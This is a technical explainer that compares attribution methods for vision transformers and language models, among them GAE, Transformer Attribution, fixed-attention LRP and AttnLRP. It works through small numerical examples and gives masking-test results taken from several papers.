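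The gradient measures how the class logit would change if one attention weight changed alone, but the softmax makes each row sum to one, so raising one weight means lowering others. If two patches have gradients of 2 and 5, both support the class, yet moving attention from the second to the first would lower the logit. A positive gradient therefore means that the patch's content counts in favour of the class, but attending to that patch more would not necessarily make the model more confident.

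### Replacing relevance with attention

The follow-up paper is by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. Its method, GAE, also goes by the names Transformer-MM, GenAtt and CheferCAM in other papers. Most of the paper concerns models that combine images with text, which need additional rules for cross-attention. For a plain ViT, GAE differs from Transformer Attribution in one factor. Where the older method multiplies the gradient by relevance, GAE multiplies it by the attention weight:

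$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R .$$

R is now a table of scores between tokens, updated once per block from the first to the last. It starts as the identity matrix because each token initially contains only its own content. Since R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R, twelve updates give the same kind of product as before, with the identity matrix already included. The map again comes from the class token's row.

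LRP relevance can be negative, because the rules for skip connections and matrix products produce scores of both signs. When an entry's gradient and relevance are both negative, their product is positive, so Transformer Attribution keeps it as support for the class. GAE avoids this by using attention weights instead of LRP relevance. Attention weights are never negative, so GAE keeps an entry only if its gradient is positive.

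GAE's main practical advantage over LRP is that it is easier to implement. LRP requires custom code for every layer, including the linear layers, LayerNorm, GELU and skip connections, and any change to the architecture may require more. GAE requires only a few hooks on the attention modules. A hook is a short function that runs when a module does, and here it stores the attention map during the forward pass and its gradient during the backward pass. Deep-learning libraries already compute gradients, so the rest of the model can stay unchanged.

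GAE is also faster than LRP. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) timed several methods on a ViT-Base over 1,000 images. GAE processed 21 images per second, and LRP processed 4. Their own method, LeGrad, processed 96, and they attribute its lead over GAE to adding the layers' maps instead of multiplying matrices. But much of GAE's multiplication is avoidable. Only the class token's row is needed, so a program can start from the last block and multiply that single row by one block's table at a time. This takes about 39,000 multiplications per block, while multiplying two full tables takes 7.6 million.

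### One block worked by hand

For example, suppose a single block has two heads and two patches, and the class token's attention to the patches is (0.3, 0.1) in head 1 and (0.1, 0.3) in head 2. The remaining 0.6 in each head goes to the class token itself and does not enter the map.

| | Head 1, patch 1 | Head 1, patch 2 | Head 2, patch 1 | Head 2, patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
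| Gradient for "cat" | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gradient for "dog" | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Attention × gradient | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

For "cat", patch 1 scores (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35. Both products for patch 2 are negative, so GAE sets them to zero and patch 2 scores 0. For "dog", patch 1 scores 0 and patch 2 scores (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25. The two maps are (0.35, 0) and (0, 0.25), so no patch scores above zero for both classes. Averaging the attention weights, as rollout does, gives (0.2, 0.2) for both classes.

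Each attention weight needs its own gradient because a single gradient-based score per head can fail to distinguish between classes. Head 1's gradients average 0.5 for both "cat" and "dog", and head 2's average 0 for both. Summing the gradients' absolute values instead gives 3 for head 1 and 2 for head 2, again for both classes. Either way, each head gets the same score for "cat" as for "dog", so the two maps are identical.

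GAE clips negative products to zero before averaging across heads, and the order matters when heads disagree. If a patch had products of 0.6 in one head and −0.4 in the other, clipping first would give 0.3 and averaging first would give 0.1. GAE therefore counts a patch's support for the class in each head but discards its evidence against the class.

### What multiplying the blocks does

Now suppose this block is the second of two, and the class to explain is "cat". In the first block, the only non-zero score is 0.2, in patch 1's row and patch 2's column. This means that patch 1's token drew on patch 2 in that block in a way that raised the logit for "cat". The class token's row of the product now gives patch 1 a score of 0.35, as before, and patch 2 a score of 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. Patch 2 has a non-zero score because its content reached the class token through patch 1.

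This is a sensible way to trace routes, but the result is not in units of the logit. The gradient in the first block already includes everything that happens later in the network, so the 0.2 is an estimate of how much the content from patch 2 added to the logit by that route. Multiplying it by 0.35 discounts it a second time.

The scores also depend on the scale of the logits. If someone multiplied every logit by ten, the model would make the same predictions. All the gradients would grow tenfold, however, while the identity matrix stayed the same. In the example, patch 1's score would rise to 3.5 and patch 2's to 3.5 × 2 = 7, so patch 2 would now rank first. Chefer and colleagues observe that multiplying by gradients typically makes the entries small. When they are small, routes through several blocks contribute little, and the map is close to a simple sum of the blocks' own tables. Expanding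 the product for two blocks shows why:

$$(I + \bar{A}^{(2)})(I + \bar{A}^{(1)}) = I + \bar{A}^{(1)} + \bar{A}^{(2)} + \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)} ,$$

with the blocks numbered from the input this time. The last term, which holds the indirect routes, is the only one that multiplies two small tables.

*SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz et al., 2024) compared attribution methods on three ViTs. Some methods that multiply tables across layers produced almost empty maps, because the product of many small numbers is close to zero. One of them did worse than random scores on a ViT-Base. GAE did not have this problem on any of the three models. The expansion also explains this result. GAE can't lose scores in this way because none of its entries is negative and its product always contains each block's table in full.

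Mehri and colleagues note that the existing method Grad-SAM is GAE with the layers' maps added instead of multiplied. They found that the early layers are often noisy, and that many methods improve when they start from the middle of the network. GAE easily beat Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, on ViT-Base, but fell behind it on EVA Large, a stronger model than the original ViTs.

### Removing parts of the 2021 method

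Chefer and colleagues tested three reduced versions of Transformer Attribution on ViT-Base. The first multiplies relevance by the attention weights instead of the gradients. The second uses only the last block, and the third uses only the second block from the input. The table gives their masking scores for maps of the predicted class, now also with the least relevant pixels masked first, and the overlap between the map and a hand-drawn outline of the object.

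| Version | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Without gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Early block only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

The last block alone comes within one point of the full method on the first test and within two on the second. The other eleven blocks therefore add little, as one would expect if the indirect routes have small scores. The early block does worse than even raw attention from the last layer. In ViT-Base, patch tokens also seem to keep enough connection with their own part of the image for a map made at the last block to be useful, despite the worry that they lose this connection as they pass through the network.

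The version that uses only the last block beat the other methods limited to that block, so Chefer and colleagues concluded that their advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients. The version without gradients weakens this conclusion a little, because it beat the same methods and lost only 1.2 points on the first test and 1.3 on the second.

Those small losses understate how much the gradients contribute, because the test used only the predicted class, for which even rollout scores fairly well. None of the ablations tested whether the map still changed with the class after the gradients were removed.

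### With and without LRP

The 2021 ablations did not include a version that keeps the gradients but removes the relevance, which is what GAE does. GAE's scores in the follow-up paper come from the same ViT-Base and the same masking tests, so they can be compared with the others. All four methods below add the identity matrix and multiply across blocks, and they differ only in what they average over the heads.

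| What the method averages | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (rollout) | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Attention × relevance | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Attention × gradient (GAE) | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| Relevance × gradient (Transformer Attribution) | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Adding gradients to rollout improves both scores, by 2.7 and 1.5 points. Adding relevance instead improves the first by 1.8 points and slightly worsens the second. With gradients included, replacing attention with relevance gains 0.3 points on one test and loses 0.5 on the other. The results are similar for maps of the true class. Transformer Attribution does better when the most relevant pixels are removed first (16.04 against 16.72 for GAE), while GAE does better when the least relevant are removed first (55.67 against 55.04).

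Chefer and colleagues called these differences "very mild" and took them as a sign that LRP can be removed. They also had evidence from two models that answer questions about pictures. VisualBERT puts image regions and words into one sequence and uses only self-attention, so the two methods again differ only in whether they use relevance or attention weights. The two methods gave very similar results on VisualBERT, though GAE was clearly better on one of the tests that removed words.

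On the other model, LXMERT, GAE itself was tested with and without LRP. Adding LRP lowered the score from 63.24 to 62.41 when the least relevant image regions were removed first, and left it at 51.10 when the most relevant were removed first. For words, the two versions differed by less than half a point on both tests. Given how much work LRP takes to implement, the paper recommends eliminating it.

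The original code's documentation, in a copy indexed by the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, also directs users to GAE and says that the follow-up paper proves the earlier results still hold without LRP. "Proves" is too strong for masking tests on three models. The tests do support the narrower claim that, once gradients are used, the 2021 method's LRP relevance adds nothing measurable to accuracy-based masking scores.

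### Where the class signal comes from

In GAE, the attention weights are the same for every class, so any difference between the maps for "cat" and "dog" must come from the gradients. In Transformer Attribution, the relevance could also contribute, since LRP starts from the chosen class. However, the scores of partial and full LRP barely changed between the two choices of class, which suggests that relevance contributes little in practice.

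Sixt and Landgraf's explanation of why LRP maps look alike for every class does not apply to gradients, because gradients pass backward through matrices with both positive and negative entries.

Using gradients alone is not enough to make a map class-specific. Chefer and colleagues note that several older methods, which carry gradients back to the pixels, give similar maps for every class in practice. They suggest that the most conspicuous regions of the image blur the class signal on the way back. Transformer Attribution and GAE take the gradients at the attention maps instead, and the ablations show that most of the useful information is in the last block, where the signal has passed through the fewest layers.

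Other methods have since used the same step to become class-specific. *There is More to Attention* turns its filtered attention maps into maps for one class by multiplying attention by its gradient before combining the layers, and changes nothing else. LeGrad uses the positive part of the gradient itself as the map, without attention weights or relevance. On a ViT-Base trained to match images with text, it scored 15.06 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, against 18.66 for GAE (lower is better). LeGrad also averages the layers and computes a separate class score from each layer's tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate whether the attention weights help, but it does show that a map built only from gradients can do well on this test.

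Jo, Jang and Park (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*. For each of 800 images, they made one map for the predicted class and another for the class with the second-highest score, then measured how differently the two maps ranked the patches.

| Method, on ViT-Base | How it uses the gradient | Difference between the two maps |
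|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Not at all | 0.000 |
| GMAR | One weight per head | 0.000 |
| Transformer Attribution | One value per attention weight, times relevance | 0.027 |
| LeGrad | One value per attention weight, used directly | 0.146 |
| Grad-CAM | To weight the features of the tokens | 0.262 |

The formula printed in the paper would give identical maps a score of 0.5, not 0, so it is safer to read the scores as a ranking than as correlations. GMAR is an existing method that corresponds to the one-weight-per-head scheme in the worked example, and it separates the classes no better than rollout.

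The low score of Transformer Attribution is more surprising, since it was designed to separate classes. Part of the reason may be the choice of the second class. The strongest rival of one dog breed is often another breed, and the evidence for both lies on the same animal. But LeGrad and Grad-CAM produced maps that differed much more for the same pairs. Relevance, the other factor in the product, probably matters too. If it is nearly the same for both classes and much larger on some patches than on others, it will mostly determine the ranking wherever the gradients for both classes are positive. GAE should have the same weakness, with attention weights in place of relevance.

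Jo and colleagues' method makes rollout class-specific by multiplying each layer's attention map by a Grad-CAM map. It scored 0.259, compared with 0.252 when they ran ordinary rollout and multiplied only the final map by Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM alone scored 0.262, so passing the class signal through the attention maps did not strengthen it.

The example pictures in the 2021 paper give a more favourable impression than the low score. In photographs with objects of two classes, Transformer Attribution highlights a different object for each class. The pictures are compatible with the score because two very different objects are easier to tell apart than two breeds of dog.

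The paper also applied the method to BERT on film reviews, where it could mark evidence for both a positive and a negative verdict. BERT had split the word "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces supported opposite verdicts. Partial LRP highlighted both positive and negative words, whichever verdict was being explained. According to Chefer and colleagues, this helped it on the benchmark because the human annotators had marked whole sentences. Such a benchmark rewards plausible maps, and a method can score higher on it by ignoring the class.

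All these comparisons used the LRP rules of 2021, so relevance computed with better rules might still separate the classes without gradients.

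## Rules that keep relevance constant through attention and normalisation

The 2021 rules keep total relevance constant by rescaling it wherever a matrix product or a skip connection has changed the total. Ali and colleagues instead identified two operations that change the total, the attention head and LayerNorm, and proposed a rule for each that needs no rescaling. With these rules, the relevance that reaches the patches is the saliency map, so there are no attention maps to multiply together. Later researchers accept the LayerNorm rule but disagree about whether relevance in the attention head should pass back through the softmax.

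### Gradient × input as a relevance rule

Gradient × input, an old and simple attribution method, multiplies each input by the derivative of the class score f with respect to that input. Ali and colleagues apply this definition to every layer, so that an input x_i of a layer has relevance R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i and an output y_j has relevance R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j. By the chain rule, these relevances satisfy the general rule from which Chefer and colleagues started. Gradient × input is therefore the version of LRP that uses the general rule at every layer without correction, and one can check whether each layer conserves total relevance.

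Total relevance stays constant through any layer where doubling all the inputs doubles all the outputs. Linear layers without a bias have this property, and so does ReLU. An attention head does not, because doubling the tokens doubles the values but also quadruples the scores that enter the softmax. LayerNorm also lacks it, because its output hardly changes when its input doubles.

### The covariance term in attention heads

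The attention head in the earlier example has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two patches whose values are 2 and 1, so its output is 1.8. Here we assume that this output is the class score. The softmax produces these weights from the input scores s = (1.39, 0).

Gradient × input gives the two values relevance of 1.6 and 0.2, which already adds up to 1.8. But it also assigns relevance to the keys and the queries, because a change in either would shift the attention weights. Each of them receives the covariance between the scores and the values, computed with the attention weights as probabilities:

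$$\text{Cov}(s, v) = 0.8 \cdot 0.2 \cdot (1.39 - 0)(2 - 1) \approx 0.22 .$$

The total is then 1.8 + 0.22 + 0.22 = 2.24, about a quarter more than the output. Swapping the patches' values would change the output to 1.2 and the covariance to −0.22, so the total would fall to 0.76.

For a whole head, with x for the tokens that supply keys and values and x′ for the tokens that supply queries, the equation is

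$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(s_{:j},\, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} .$$

Ali and colleagues derive it by assuming that the scores and tokens average zero, though the general formula in their appendix reduces to the same covariance without that assumption. The last term is rarely zero, because the scores are computed from the tokens. It is positive for a head that attends most to the patches that favour the class, and negative for a head that attends most to the others. Gradient × input therefore gives some heads too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

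Chefer and colleagues' unnormalised rules tripled the relevance at an attention head, whereas gradient × input increases it by a quarter here. The results differ because their code passes relevance through the softmax unchanged, while gradient × input uses the softmax's actual derivative, which is small.

### The collapse in LayerNorm

LayerNorm divides each centred token vector by √(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of its entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ali and colleagues show that gradient × input leaves only a fraction of the relevance:

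$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}}\right) \sum_i R(y_i) .$$

With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 0.000001, the fraction of relevance that survives is about one millionth. If the variance were as small as ε, half the relevance would survive, but LayerNorm would no longer normalise its input to unit variance.

A token with four entries illustrates the effect on individual scores. Let x = (3, 3, 1, 1), with mean 2 and variance 1, and let the gradient of the class score at the LayerNorm output be (3, 0, 1, 0). The calculation ignores ε.

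| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Output y | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Relevance of the output | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Relevance of the input, gradient × input | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Relevance of the input, divisor held constant | 6 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The scores in the fourth row sum to exactly zero, although individually they are not small. They describe how the class score would respond to small changes in each entry, but they no longer divide the score among the entries. In a ViT, the final LayerNorm is directly before the classifier and has no skip connection around it, so gradient × input loses nearly the whole total near the start of the backward pass.

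### Two rules and a change to the forward pass

Both remedies treat part of the operation as a constant. In an attention head, Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights p_ij fixed at the values they had for this image. The head is then an ordinary linear layer, and the plain LRP rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j) .$$

Here p_ij is the weight of token i in the output for token j. This is the fixed-attention rule, which Ali and colleagues call the AH-rule and later papers call CP-LRP. In the example with two patches, the values keep their relevance of 1.6 and 0.2, and the keys and queries get none.

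In LayerNorm they hold the divisor constant. Only the subtraction of the mean is left, which is also linear. Writing N for the number of entries in the average and δ_ij for a number that is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \tfrac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j) .$$

The last row of the table follows this rule, and the total is 2 again. Entry 2 receives −3 even though its own output had no relevance, because it raises the mean that LayerNorm subtracts from the other entries.

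These formulas can be implemented with a standard function in deep-learning libraries, "detach" in PyTorch, which leaves a number unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights in every head and the divisor in every LayerNorm, then run ordinary gradient × input on the modified network, whose predictions stay the same. On a text model this took 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient × input and 0.016 for GAE, because there are fewer gradients to compute. Ease of implementation was GAE's main practical advantage, and this version of LRP is about as easy to implement.

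The activation function in the MLP needs the same treatment. At an input of 1, the general rule multiplies relevance by 1.29 as it passes back through GELU, whereas ReLU would leave it unchanged. According to Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, applied LRP rules only inside the attention part and not to this activation. The usual remedy is the identity rule, which gives the input to GELU exactly the relevance of its output.

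These rules also remove one obstacle to class-specific maps, because the plain rule keeps negative contributions. Sixt and Landgraf's argument that LRP maps converge to the same picture for every class depends on rules that discard them.

### What the first tests showed

Ali and colleagues tested their rules on seven text datasets, one dataset of molecules and one of images. The image dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each digit cut into irregular patches called superpixels. The superpixels formed the nodes of a graph, and the model that classified it was a two-layer graph transformer called Graphormer, not a ViT.

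One experiment started with an empty input, added the most relevant parts first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability.

| Method (higher is better) | Film reviews (SST-2) | MNIST superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.664 | 0.324 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.358 |
| GAE | 0.821 | 0.426 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 0.862 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.942 |
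| With the fixed-attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| With the LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| With both rules | 0.908 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm rule. Adding the fixed-attention rule to it helps very little on these two datasets, but raised the score from 0.735 to 0.750 on a dataset of emotions in tweets.

The MNIST column is weak evidence for conservation. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of each method's relevance scores with the model's output. On MNIST, the sums from gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output, while those from their own method followed it closely, apart from small losses that they attribute to biases in the linear layers. Yet the two methods scored 0.942 and 0.948, because the test depends only on how a method ranks the superpixels, which can be good even when the scores add up to the wrong number. A digit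 on an empty background is also a much easier target than an object in a photograph.

### AttnLRP and the softmax

Holding the attention weights constant means that no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the rule misses any influence a patch has by directing attention. For example, if a dog's lead in one patch makes the network attend to the dog's head in another, the lead has influenced the prediction but receives no relevance for doing so.

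Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send relevance through the whole attention operation, with a separate rule for each step.

For the products, they divide relevance equally between the two factors. They justify this with Shapley values, which in game theory credit each player with its average contribution over all possible teams. Both factors of a product are equally necessary, so each gets half. Chefer and colleagues reached the same split by normalisation.

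For normalisation layers, Achtibat and colleagues pass relevance unchanged through the division by √(ε + Var) and treat the subtraction of the mean as a linear layer. In practice this is the LayerNorm rule of Ali and colleagues, but Achtibat and colleagues also derive it from deep Taylor decomposition, with zero as the reference point.

The softmax gets a new rule. They approximate it by its Taylor expansion at the actual scores, which gives

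$$R(s_i) = s_i \left( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j) \right),$$

where s_i is a score before the softmax and a_i the attention weight after it. Arras and colleagues prove that this is just gradient × input applied to the softmax.

In the example with two patches, the output has relevance 1.8. Half of this, 0.9, goes to the values, and the other half goes to the attention weights, divided as (0.8, 0.1). The rule then assigns the first score 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11. The second score is zero, so its relevance is also zero. Only 0.11 of the 0.9 that entered the softmax comes out, so the total leaving the attention head is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01 instead of 1.8.

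A softmax over N scores produces weights of 1/N even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't depend on the scores. Achtibat and colleagues compare this part to the bias of a linear layer, which also absorbs relevance, and count the missing 0.79 as preserved there. This is reasonable, but the patch scores then no longer add up to the logit.

The alternative is to make the softmax pass on all the relevance it receives, as Chefer and colleagues' code does. In the example, the second score would then receive 0.1 although its value is zero. LRP then has to distribute that 0.1 among the terms that add up to the score, which requires dividing by zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried this approach on the language model LLaMA 2, with their own rules in all other layers. Relevance values grew to around 10¹⁵, compared with values between −4 and 4 under their softmax rule, and the heatmap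 looked like random noise.

Their rule also behaves oddly when the same constant is added to both scores. Adding 10 doesn't change the softmax output, so the attention weights and the prediction stay the same. But the formula multiplies by the score itself, so the scores' relevance changes from (0.11, 0) to (0.91, −0.80), which has the same sum but divides it differently between the patches.

### Results on vision transformers

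On ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues found that the plain rule in the linear layers makes maps noisy. They replaced it with the γ-rule, an older LRP rule that strengthens contributions with the same sign as the neuron's sum. For a neuron with a positive sum,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j + \gamma \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^{+}}\, R_j .$$

With γ = 0 this is the plain rule, and as γ grows it approaches the rule that keeps only positive contributions. For contributions of 4, 1 and −3, the plain rule gives the inputs 2, 0.5 and −1.5 times the neuron's relevance. With γ = 0.25 the factors are 1.54, 0.38 and −0.92, so evidence against the class still counts, but less.

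When a neuron's sum is negative, the γ-rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. This avoids an error in the 2021 rules, which could credit the wrong input in such cases.

The test used 3,200 random ImageNet images. Achtibat and colleagues recorded the logit of the explained class as they set pixels to zero, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most. If the map is faithful, the logit should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two curves.

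| Method (higher is better) | ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | ViT-L, 16-pixel patches | ViT-L, 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Fixed-attention rule, plain rule in linear layers | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Fixed-attention rule, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

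AttnLRP clearly beats KernelSHAP, which is impressive because KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from 2,000 altered copies of each image, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from the γ-rule, which raises the fixed-attention method's score on ViT-B by 3.53 points. Propagating relevance through the softmax as well adds 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues call this gain minimal for standard ViTs and recommend skipping this step if speed matters. Without the γ-rule, Ali and colleagues' method does slightly worse than GAE on ViT-B. It also scores low on SaCo, a test that compares the size of each relevance score with the size of its effect.

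Two features of the experiment favour the LRP methods. The γ values, 0.25 for the layer that turns patches into tokens and 0.05 for the MLPs, were chosen by searching for the combination that did best on this kind of masking test. Several other methods were tuned too, but GAE and rollout had only a threshold for discarding outliers. LRP also scores each pixel separately, whereas GAE scores whole patches, so masking by LRP scores can remove a few decisive pixels from a patch and leave the rest. Achtibat and colleagues left out Transformer Attribution because its LRP rules had been numerically unstable in preliminary experiments, so the table does not compare AttnLRP with the 2021 method.

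The extra rules matter more in language models. On Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93 with LLaMA 2, against 7.85 for the fixed-attention rule. About half of that gain came from the attention rules and the rest from LLaMA 2's MLPs, which multiply two activations together, unlike those in a standard ViT.

### Should relevance pass through the softmax?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and records how much the logit changes. The experiments used the text model BERT-base and two collections of film reviews, with words removed by masking them from attention. On the short reviews of SST, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for the fixed-attention rule and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer reviews of IMDB, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

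You et al. then switched off the softmax rule in one layer at a time, and in growing groups of layers. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and late layers. In early layers, keeping AttnLRP's rule sometimes worked better. They suspect the problem comes from the Taylor expansion, which describes the softmax only near the current scores. If several scores are large and similar, small changes have little effect on the weights, but removing a word can change them a lot.

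Their other objection is that the even split makes relevance depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, a network that multiplies 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers relevance of 6, 6 and 12, while a network that multiplies 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to each number in both networks, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero.

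To see whether this matters in a trained model, You and colleagues trained a small attention network to recognise MNIST digits. The network has no softmax, so it can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The two orders gave identical predictions, but AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither set of scores agreed with leave-one-out (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07).

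A standard ViT has a softmax between the two products, which fixes their order, so the ambiguity cannot arise in the same form. But the example still weakens the argument for equal shares. In attention, the values get half the relevance and the queries and keys get at most a quarter each, only because the network multiplies by the values last.

Leave-one-out is not a perfect standard either. If either of two ears is enough for the model to predict "dog", removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. You et al. also ran deletion tests on the same models, and the methods ranked differently. AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST (0.83 against 0.79), and the fixed-attention rule was ahead on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36).

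Arras and colleagues used a task in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. A good explanation should highlight the verb's subject, so they measured how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, using only sentences that the model got right.

| Model and test (higher is better) | Fixed-attention rule | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, correlation with leave-one-out, SST | 0.52 | 0.22 |
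| BERT-base, correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| BERT-base, subject in the top two | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 small, subject in the top two | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, subject in the top two | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B, area between masking curves | 6.06 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP performs better on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The two results on BERT also conflict, since AttnLRP finds the subject more often but agrees less with leave-one-out. The subject test assumes the model relies on the subject, which is likely but not certain when its answer is correct.

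All but one of these rows concern text. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), which extends LRP to transformers with more complicated structures, compares the two rules on images. In its ablation, the Taylor rule for the softmax retained 0.29 of the relevance, and the fixed-attention rule retained 0.82. On ViT-B, the Taylor rule located the object better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. Nishankar and colleagues still chose the fixed-attention rule, and they describe the Taylor version as a contrast-enhanced heuristic.

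The figure of 0.29 is consistent with the two-patch example, where most of the relevance that enters the softmax stays there. It shows that AttnLRP's map does not divide the logit among the patches, though the masking results on ViTs suggest that the map does not rank them wrongly. Holding the attention weights fixed is the better choice for claims such as "this patch contributed 30% of the logit". For ranking patches in a standard ViT, this choice hardly matters on present evidence, and the rule for the linear layers matters much more.

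### Relevance for positions

Even with perfect rules inside the network, some relevance goes missing at the entrance if a map leaves out the position vectors. Bakish and colleagues use the plain rule to divide the relevance of each token's first state, z_i, between the patch's own vector E_i and its position vector P_i:

$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon} .$$

If an entry of the patch vector is 3 and the matching entry of the position vector is 1, the position entry gets a quarter of the relevance. Everything else follows AttnLRP.

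In DeiT, a family of ViTs with an improved training recipe, the position vectors' measured share of the relevance was 17% in the tiny model, 22% in the small model and 9% in the base model. The final map adds the relevance of each position vector to that of the patch at the same position.

On ImageNet, they masked pixels and tracked accuracy. These are the results for maps of the predicted class.

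| Model | Least relevant first (higher is better): AttnLRP | With positions | Most relevant first (lower is better): AttnLRP | With positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT Tiny | 43.83 | 50.13 | 2.80 | 3.58 |
| DeiT Small | 50.66 | 53.48 | 10.51 | 9.14 |
| DeiT Base | 52.19 | 54.97 | 10.78 | 9.92 |

Adding positions improved the scores in every case when the least relevant pixels were removed first, by 4.0 points on average. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the new method scored worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, including those using maps for the true class, by up to 1.2 points. Its maps overlapped better with hand-drawn object outlines, by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

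This pattern fits the example pictures, where AttnLRP highlights a few patches and the relevance of positions spreads over the whole object. A broader map keeps more of the object intact when the least relevant pixels are removed first, but it is no better at finding the few patches that matter most.

The meaning of a position's relevance in a heatmap is less clear. The position vector for the top-left patch is the same in every image, and masking the patch's pixels does not remove it. A deletion test can therefore measure only the effect of the patch's content, although part of its score in the map comes from its position. Bakish and colleagues also keep only positive relevance when they sum the entries of each vector, so the finished map does not sum to the logit even though their rule for positions restores conservation. Their image tests do not separate the effect of dropping negative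 relevance from that of the position vectors.

### Repairing the gradient for other methods

Detaching a factor and halving a product both change the backward pass, so they can improve other gradient-based methods. Mehri and colleagues, who also wrote *SkipPLUS*, developed this idea in *LibraGrad* (2025). Their criterion is a form of completeness in which gradient × input, summed over the inputs and all the biases, must equal the output. This holds exactly in a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, but not in a transformer, because of operations such as attention, LayerNorm and GELU.

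LibraGrad restores the equality by setting the gradients on some backward paths to zero (pruning) and scaling the gradients on others. For a product of two activations, gradient × input gives twice the correct total. Pruning the path to one factor corrects this, as does halving the gradients to both. The first option corresponds to the fixed-attention rule and the second to AttnLRP's even split. The method leaves the forward pass unchanged and requires no extra computation.

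Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on eight architectures, four model sizes and four datasets. It improved existing gradient-based methods on masking tests, completeness and overlap with the object, and the improved methods outperformed those designed for transformers. It also worked on MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention. Much of the problem with gradients in a ViT must therefore come from operations that other architectures share.

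## Extending the method to other transformer architectures

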